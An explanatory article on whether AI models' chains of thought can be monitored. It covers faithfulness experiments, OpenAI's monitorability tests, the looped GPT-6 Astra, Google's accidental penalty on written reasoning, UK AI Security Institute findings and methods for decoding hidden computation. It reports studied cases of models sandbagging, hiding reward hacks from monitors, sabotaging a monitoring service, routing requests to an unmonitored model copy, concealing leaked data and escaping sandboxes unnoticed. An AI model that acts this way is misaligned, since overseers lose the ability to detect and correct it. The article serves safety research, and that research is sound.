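Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the series is long enough, and they think the Google DeepMind experiments very likely tested that level. They looked for failures at lower levels, using harmless tasks such as medical diagnosis. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to use a patient's record to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and generated many chains of thought with and without it.

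Let $p_1$ be the share of correct answers with the detail and $p_0$ the share without it. The detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the detail and 40 percent without it, $R$ is 0.2, so the detail influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The true fraction could be higher, because the model may also have used the detail on problems it could have solved without it.

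The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought, to exclude answers it had reached before it started writing. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The chains of thought almost never used either detail as a reason.

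To test whether the model applied the missing detail in a single silent step at the end, the researchers took chains of thought written without the detail and added the detail to the prompt only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came from small changes to the reasoning along the way, which puts these failures at level 2.

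A patient's sex is a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, and the model had no reason to conceal it. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that a monitor can miss something important even when a model needs to write out its reasoning. An unstated preference could influence a long chain of reasoning in the same way.

Some decisions also form before a model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would use an external tool. In some cases, the classifiers succeeded before the model produced its first reasoning token. Changing the activations that represented the decision reversed the model's behavior in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought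 often justified the new choice.

Some decisions are hard to predict from a model's activations before it reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would choose to intervene in a situation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the model's activations before reasoning scored 0.66, compared with 0.63 for predictions from the text of the prompt alone. The decision became readable only near the end of the chain of thought. When the same model had to decide without reasoning, predictions from its activations at the same point in the prompt scored 0.997. Allowing the model to reason seems to have delayed the decision, which gave the written steps a chance to affect it.

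The best reply to the objection about motives is that even if a model silently decides to sabotage a project, it still has to work out how, which includes finding a weakness, choosing a method and avoiding detection. METR's results suggest that if this work is difficult, a monitor could often detect it even if the model never explained its motive. The reply is much weaker for a simple harmful act, or for one whose steps look the same as honest work.

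### OpenAI's test suite

OpenAI built a broader set of tests to measure how well monitors do across many kinds of behavior. The company introduced it in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention tests change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's behavior.
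- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

The main score, g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a later study that uses it, explains:

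$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. If a monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs and clears 80 of the honest ones, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

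The true positive rate is harder to calculate in intervention tests, because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. OpenAI estimates the hint's influence by comparing results with and without it, and Bürger and colleagues later used the same method. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a definition based on changed outcomes excludes cases where an intervention affects a model's reasoning but not its final behavior. In those cases, a monitor could miss a dangerous thought without lowering its score.

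OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Extra time to reason also helped monitors more when they could read the chain of thought. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, the tendency to please the user too much. Models may not need to write out any reasoning in order to agree with a user, which would explain the low scores, but OpenAI's results don't establish the cause.

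Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to run the smaller model this way a "monitorability tax". Larger models do more computation for each token, which may let them leave more of their reasoning unwritten. But OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

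Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, and monitorability rose in the early stages. Two runs are too few to rule out a decline with more training. One test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, appeared to show a drop late in a run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) later traced the drop to a statistical error. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, so many of the apparent cases were chance differences between small samples. The corrected method uses some of the samples to select problems on which an intervention has a clear effect, and the rest to calculate the score. Under this method, too few problems qualified in the late stages to give a reliable result.

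OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint or done "something sketchy". This helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new chain of thought before it, so the replies evidently revealed less than the reasoning did. Follow-up questions can sometimes recover information missing from the original text, but OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

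### Whether a partial record is enough

Some researchers think the chain of thought is the wrong place to look for a model's reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations for why models do better when they write out steps: the reasoning happens mainly in the written text, it happens mainly in the network's hidden states, or the extra computation matters more than either. Wang thinks the evidence favors hidden states as the default assumption. For example, researchers can use a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be correct before it finishes writing out the reasoning. Changing a small number of features can also improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and in larger models the improvement is nearly as large as the one from a chain of thought.

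*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning can perform about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, which is further evidence against taking written steps at face value. Like the gains from filler tokens, this suggests that part of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from the additional computation, regardless of what the steps contain. But Fan and Xiao's results show that filler can't replace the written steps on a sufficiently serial task.

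Wang's view is compatible with monitoring, because the limit on silent steps applies even if all the reasoning happens in hidden states. Wang accepts that chains of thought are most useful to monitors when harmful behavior requires step-by-step computation. Many of the studies behind the paper changed the amount of computation along with the factor under test, so Wang treats the conclusion as a working hypothesis.

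A chain of thought can also be incomplete without being misleading. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that tests with hints confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness, because they count any chain of thought that omits an influential hint as unfaithful. On multi-hop questions, many of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful in this way were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models.

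Guan and colleagues give an example from long multiplication. A model may omit the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor can fill it in and still follow the calculation. A partial record is much better evidence of how a model did something than of why, because a monitor can't fill in a missing motive in the same way. The same written steps may be compatible with several motives.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

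Developers might be able to train models to write more useful chains of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose rewarding a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount that one thing tells us about another:

$$I(Z; O \mid X) = I(Z; Y \mid X) + I(Z; O \mid X, Y)$$

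Here $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property the monitor is meant to detect, such as cheating. The left side is the information the chain of thought gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The first term on the right is the part of that information about $Y$, and the second is the rest. If a model needs its chain of thought to produce the output, the left side must be greater than zero. But all the information could be in the second term, for instance if the chain of thought explains how a program works without any clue that the program cheats. So a chain of thought that a model needs for its task may be of no use to the monitor.

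The proposed reward increases the left side, which doesn't require anyone to label examples of cheating. During training, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The software calculates how probable each output is given its own chain of thought, then compares this with its average probability given all 16:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

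If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and an average probability of 0.2 across chains of thought, the estimate is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. The estimate is zero if every chain of thought predicts the output equally well.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters, using three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In the coding task, a model could pass by writing code that worked only for two visible tests. In the math task, any negative number counted as a correct answer. In the third, the model had to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, but the reward depended only on whether the result had valid syntax.

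On the math and Lean tasks, models trained only on the flawed reward learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the loophole. An extra reward for satisfying a monitor made the reasoning more misleading on all three tasks, including coding. When the researchers also added the information reward, the monitor stayed accurate. The model stopped cheating on the coding task and never started on the math task, but it still cheated on some Lean problems.

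A separate model also graded how completely each chain of thought explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Training reward | Coding | Math | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Completeness alone is a poor measure of honesty. The completeness score on math was already 3.3 when the model was learning to fool the monitor, and adding the information reward hardly changed it.

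A model might exploit the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The answer then appeared at least twice in 55 percent of its chains of thought, compared with 4 percent under the standard prompt. The estimated information rose only slightly. Copying brings little benefit if other chains of thought for the same prompt predict the same answer. A separate model judged about 1 percent of responses to be deliberate attempts to exploit the reward.

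The method is designed for properties that depend on the output, such as whether code cheats. Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it would work for properties of the model itself, such as awareness that it is being tested. If two motives would lead a model to the same output, the reward does not encourage it to state which one it has.

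## What has been observed in models released in 2026

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the company had built the model with "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Safety researchers worried that people would no longer be able to supervise such a model by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI then found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline is well documented, but researchers disagree about how much looping contributed to it.

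### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each token's vector through some of its layers several times before picking a token. Imagine a network with 60 layers whose middle 40 run twice, and give it the Dallas prompt:

1. Layers 1 to 10 process the prompt as usual.
2. Layers 11 to 50 run for the first time. Suppose "Texas" becomes available at layer 45, but the layers that can look up a state's capital are around layer 30. In an ordinary network, "Texas" has arrived too late.
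3. The output of layer 50 goes back to layer 11, and the same 40 layers run again with the same parameters. The vector now contains "Texas" before it reaches layer 30, so the network can retrieve "Austin".
4. Layers 51 to 60 turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

If $a$ layers come before the loop, $b$ layers are inside it, $c$ come after it, and the loop runs $k$ times, then the number of serial steps in one forward pass is

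$$L = a + kb + c$$

In this example, a network with 60 layers of parameters performs 10 + 2 × 40 + 10 = 100 steps. Running the loop five times would give 220 steps, again with no new parameters and no written tokens.

The second run automatically feeds late results back into earlier layers, as Biran and colleagues did by hand with back-patching. Looping could also help with a problem Wang, Yue and colleagues found in small transformers, which could use a fact as a second hop only if their upper layers held a separate copy of it. A looped network can use the same copy for both hops.

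Looping is also commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* But it makes monitoring harder, because the intermediate result passes from one run to the next as a vector rather than as words.

Some researchers call reasoning in a form that people can't reliably read "neuralese". A looped transformer with a fixed number of runs is a limited step in that direction, because any computation longer than $L$ steps still has to go through the text.

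### The argument over Astra

*The Information* cited an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was also alarmed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about CoT monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and Hashim reads the reply as an argument that OpenAI has used it cautiously. GPT-4 could do little in one forward pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning.

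That is a constraint, but doubling a network's depth can help a lot on some tasks. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to track shuffled objects, about five extra layers doubled the length of the series a model could follow. If that trend continued, going from 24 layers to 48 would make the series about 32 times as long. The gain would probably be much smaller for chains of recalled facts. Pachocki was also comparing Astra with a model from 2023. Outsiders would need to know Sol's depth to judge whether depth explains the change since Sol, and he didn't give it in his reply.

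Some critics objected to the precedent more than to the amount of looping. They think no company should trade any monitorability for performance, because competitors may then feel free to go further. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

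### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports results from the company's monitorability suite. Sol served as the monitor. It read only Astra's chain of thought in one condition, only Astra's actions and answers in another, and everything in a third.

Averaged across the tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read everything also did worse. Those that saw only actions did better, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential sales figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions.

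OpenAI attributes most of the decline in CoT monitorability to shorter chains of thought. At the same effort setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the monitorability gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length.

The gap didn't close in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. This resembles the medical experiments of Bürger and colleagues, in which a detail influenced a diagnosis without appearing among the stated reasons. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly called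 it a way around a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI's test for this, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
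|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow the instruction | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that follow the instruction in the UK AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate failures caught by a CoT monitor when the model has orders to evade it | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| Mathematics time horizon without a chain of thought, from the institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

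A model can change the style of its chain of thought without hiding its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem, it did so, but every step of the calculation was still readable. Control over content is more worrying. OpenAI asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the right answer. The question requires little more than recalling a fact, so this example doesn't show that Astra can hide long reasoning behind unrelated text.

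The third row of the table comes from a test of sandbagging on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models underperformed when told to, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. Reading the actions as well would hardly help, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which has access to the whole record, caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

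### Harmful tasks with and without written reasoning

In a more demanding test, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a mathematics problem while it worked on a software task, and to hide the numerical answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything always noticed the extra mathematics. This fits the argument that a model has to write out long serial work where a monitor can find it.

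OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought, but its sabotage tests suggest a wider risk. The company gave Astra a coding assignment along with a secret sabotage task, such as disabling a monitoring service. With step-by-step instructions for the sabotage, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. In the runs where it succeeded, its chains of thought got longer as its reasoning budget increased, so it was writing a good deal without giving itself away. As Bürger and colleagues warned, a model may need to write for its task without needing to write about the harmful part.

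Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better. Astra almost never evaded a specialized monitor that saw the full record. In one successful evasion, it sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a narrow test within legitimate work.

Astra sometimes writes a shorter chain of thought just because it has been told about a monitor. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a chain-of-thought monitor caught every successful attack. When they said that a monitor was reading the chain of thought, but didn't ask Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no chain of thought at all, even at the highest effort settings. A monitor with access to the actions still caught all of them.

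The model and the attack were the same in both conditions, so a difference in architecture or general ability can't explain the change. Those factors may explain why Astra was able to attack without writing about it, but the warning influenced whether it did. OpenAI told Astra to attack because the model rarely did so unprompted, so the result doesn't show how often Astra would choose both to misbehave and to avoid writing about it.

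### Looping or a stronger model

Greenblatt and other critics blame the added depth of computation that models can do without writing text. The mechanism they propose is clear: a looped model can finish more dependent steps before it has to write. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports large gains for Astra on serial tasks, which fits their explanation.

Raschka (2026) argues in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that nothing links the decline in monitorability to looping. His simpler explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer errors, so it has less to work through and correct in writing, and its chain of thought gets shorter whatever its architecture.

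Fewer errors can explain why a chain of thought has fewer false starts, but they alone can't explain why it is empty on a task that takes several steps, because the model still has to do those steps somewhere. A model could also get better at silent reasoning without loops, since better training may let it recall facts earlier in the network or combine steps that a weaker model does one by one. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the launch, Pachocki names improved pretraining as one reason that OpenAI can rely less on CoT monitoring. The other reasons he gives are that models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and that this reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.

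In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the increase in CoT controllability. Controllability measures whether a model can follow instructions about its written reasoning, but looping would be expected mainly to increase what the model can do without writing. The card doesn't rule out that looping increased Astra's ability to reason without writing, or that this ability led to the shorter chains of thought behind most of the decline. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

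Raschka's explanation also doesn't account for the increase in controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported low controllability as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, and found that controllability fell with more post-training. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The increase is correlated with the gain in silent ability, but another change in training could have produced both.

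To separate the effect of looping from that of general capability, a developer could train a looped and an unlooped model on the same data with the same post-training, adjusting their sizes until they reached equal perplexity. The developer could then compare how much reasoning each model can do without writing it out and how well a monitor can follow its chain of thought. If looping is responsible, the looped model should do more unwritten reasoning and its chain of thought should be harder to monitor. If general capability is responsible, the two models should differ little. A second pair with the same architecture but different perplexities would show how much general capability contributes by itself.

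A smaller study could test the part of Raschka's explanation about errors. Researchers could mark the false starts and corrections in Sol's chains of thought and check whether these are the parts missing from Astra's. If Astra also leaves out steps that Sol got right the first time, it must be doing more than avoiding mistakes. This comparison can't replace the paired training runs, because OpenAI changed the architecture, pretraining and later training between Sol and Astra.

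### Google's accidental penalty

Models can also stop writing about something because training discourages them from mentioning it. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra's chain of thought. In October 2026, Google described how such pressure, applied by accident, affected a model.

During a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The run wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon:

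| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating much less, although its solutions suggested that it was cheating more. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because features associated with hacking aren't a direct count of hacks, but it suggests that the model mostly added silent hacks to the ones it still discussed.

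Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This comparison is considerably stronger evidence of cause than a difference between two released models would be, though Google studied only a small run.

The result shows that a model can become less open about its behavior without a change in architecture. It doesn't show that the model had learned to compute more steps internally. The model may always have been able to take these shortcuts without mentioning them, and the penalty may only have removed a habit of writing about them. The two cases look much the same to a monitor, but the remedies differ. A developer can hide the chain of thought from graders to protect a useful habit, but this won't make a model write out steps it no longer needs to write.

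Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because training had compressed it and in another because the model had learned to fool a monitor. An information reward like the one Anwar and colleagues proposed improved monitorability in all three, so at least some of what a model leaves unwritten can be recovered. The experiments don't establish that the same training would work on a model like Astra.

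### The UK institute's December findings

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models from different companies before their release. In December 2026, it published its results on what models can do without writing out their reasoning and whether they recognize when they are being tested.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. The institute had warned in OpenAI's system card that its first estimate might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

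Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute told them what to leave out, and it has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Test awareness is a separate problem from silent reasoning, because it makes a model's good behavior harder to interpret even if the model writes out every step of its reasoning. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

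Researchers often detect test awareness by reading the chain of thought, so the two problems can combine. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Since Astra writes less, its true rate could be higher. A lower score in a later model could mean that it was less aware of tests or only that it had stopped writing about them.

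The institute also tested monitors that see only a model's actions, as they would if the model reasoned silently. It asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off but still refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. An unreleased model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute didn't identify, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts.

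The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Like CoT monitoring, action monitoring therefore seems to be weaker when the harmful task takes fewer visible steps.

### Limits of evidence from released models

In tests, researchers know when a model has misbehaved because they tempted it to or told it to, but in ordinary use they usually know only what a monitor flagged. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and found 34 cases of more serious misbehavior by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be, but the count would also fall if Astra were better at escaping the monitor's notice. Leaving false alarms aside, the same drop would appear if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught its misbehavior 47 percent as often.

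Such a large loss of detection seems unlikely for blatant actions, since monitors with full access caught every attack on the decoy server. It's harder to rule out for subtle actions such as deliberately poor work, which OpenAI's production monitoring often missed in tests for sandbagging.

Tests that instruct a model to hide its reasoning measure whether it can, so they may overstate the risk from a model that may never form a plan to hide. Tests of how a model behaves may understate the risk, because the model may be behaving well because it detects the test. Neither kind of test measures how often a released model reasons its way to something harmful without writing that reasoning down. Estimating this would require a way to identify such cases without relying on the chain of thought or the monitor.

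Outside researchers have even less access. OpenAI hides Astra's raw chain of thought from users and does not plan to offer a mode that turns reasoning off. The UK institute found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Academic groups can train small looped and ordinary transformers and compare them, but a difference at that scale would not show how much of Astra's unwritten reasoning is due to its loops.

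## Whether unwritten steps can be read from activations

A company that runs a model can record its activations as well as its text. If a tool could translate those activations into words, an overseer would lose less information about the model's reasoning when it stopped writing out its steps. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are a clean test of such a tool because a reader can't infer the model's computation from them.

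### Decoding the computation behind a row of dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran this test on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question with known intermediate values:

- a recalled fact plus a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93
- the sum of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
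- the last letter of a recalled name, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- a chain of equations with made-up variable names, in which the model has to compute every intermediate value from numbers in the prompt

Both models got more answers right with filler between the question and the answer, as Claude and Gemini had in Greenblatt's tests. Kimi K2.5, a newer reasoning model, supplied its own filler in 71 percent of attempts when given examples and told not to reason in words.

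The filler positions relay information from the question to the position that produces the answer. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally puts up to 15.8 percent of its attention on the question. With filler in between, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent, while 13 to 18 percent went to the filler, which had itself drawn on the question. When the task was to add two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

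To test whether the answer depends on these contents, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question into its run on the other. Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of pairs. On the equations, similar copying raised the other answer from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it only 6 percent of the time. The contents of the filler positions therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it, perhaps because the model still has direct access to the original question.

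The lens also located the information accurately. For sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93 percent of the effect of transplanting the whole row. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

These checks used the known intermediate values, which an auditor wouldn't have. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a method that works without them:

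1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across many examples, to remove tokens that always score highly.
3. Add up the remainders over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Show this list to another language model, the judge, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was reasoning about.

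Leaving aside a cutoff for low-scoring tokens, the score of token $v$ in example $i$ is

$$S_i(v) = \sum_{\ell,\,p} \left( P_i^{\ell,p}(v) - \bar{P}^{\ell,p}(v) \right)$$

where $P_i^{\ell,p}(v)$ is the probability that the lens gives the token at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $\bar{P}$ is the average across examples. The table shows how often the right intermediate value was among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be there. The figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly.

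| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Last letter, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Last letter, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The scores with a judge partly reflect facts the judge can recall. On DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, and the judge, Sonnet, still named both correct numbers in 39 percent of cases. The list also contained the names of elements, so Sonnet could presumably recall their atomic numbers. In those cases it was solving the problem again from traces of the question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found the same flaw in other methods of putting activations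 into words. The equations are better evidence because they use made-up names, so a judge can't recall the values from memory. On the equations, the lens found the value 82 percent of the time without a judge's help.

Brauer and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that have no reason to hide anything, working on tasks that split into steps whose results can be named. An intention to deceive is harder to find than the number 74 because it may not correspond to any single token.

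### Models trained to reason in vectors

Some developers remove the text on purpose. A training method called CODI teaches a model to solve problems both with written steps and with a fixed number of vectors in their place. It pushes the model's activations just before the answer to be the same either way. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer transformer like this and gave it six vectors in which to work through

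$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Each state $s_t$ depends on the one before, so the researchers knew which intermediate values to expect and in what order.

With two hops, the intermediate state $s_2$ was readable in all six vectors. Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input and restored the correct activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker that opens the reasoning repaired every answer. Restoring them at the first vector repaired about 80 percent of answers, at the second up to about 70 percent, and at later vectors none, although $s_2$ was still readable there. With three hops, both intermediate states appeared. With four to 31 hops, usually only the last one or two did.

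The arithmetic helps explain why the model could skip the earlier states. If $x_t$ is 10, then $s_{t-1} = 7$ gives 71 and $s_{t-1} = 12$ gives 121, and both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. Because different earlier states can lead to the same result, a model can often get the answer from the last few inputs. With a prime modulus such as 53, the remainders differ (18 and 15). When Liang and Pan used prime moduli, the model's accuracy dropped and the intermediate states became faint or disappeared.

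The hidden steps followed the expected sequence only on short chains. When a reading tool finds only the last state in a long chain, the model may never have computed the others one by one, so the result doesn't show that the tool failed. An auditor who expects activations to contain every written step could therefore misread them, though a three-layer model is weak evidence about how large models would behave.

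### What Claude can put into words

Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and 14 colleagues wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems. The researchers claim that a small part of Claude's activations holds the concepts it can report and reason with flexibly, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

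For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

which measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ alters the last layer's vectors at that position and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one context. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

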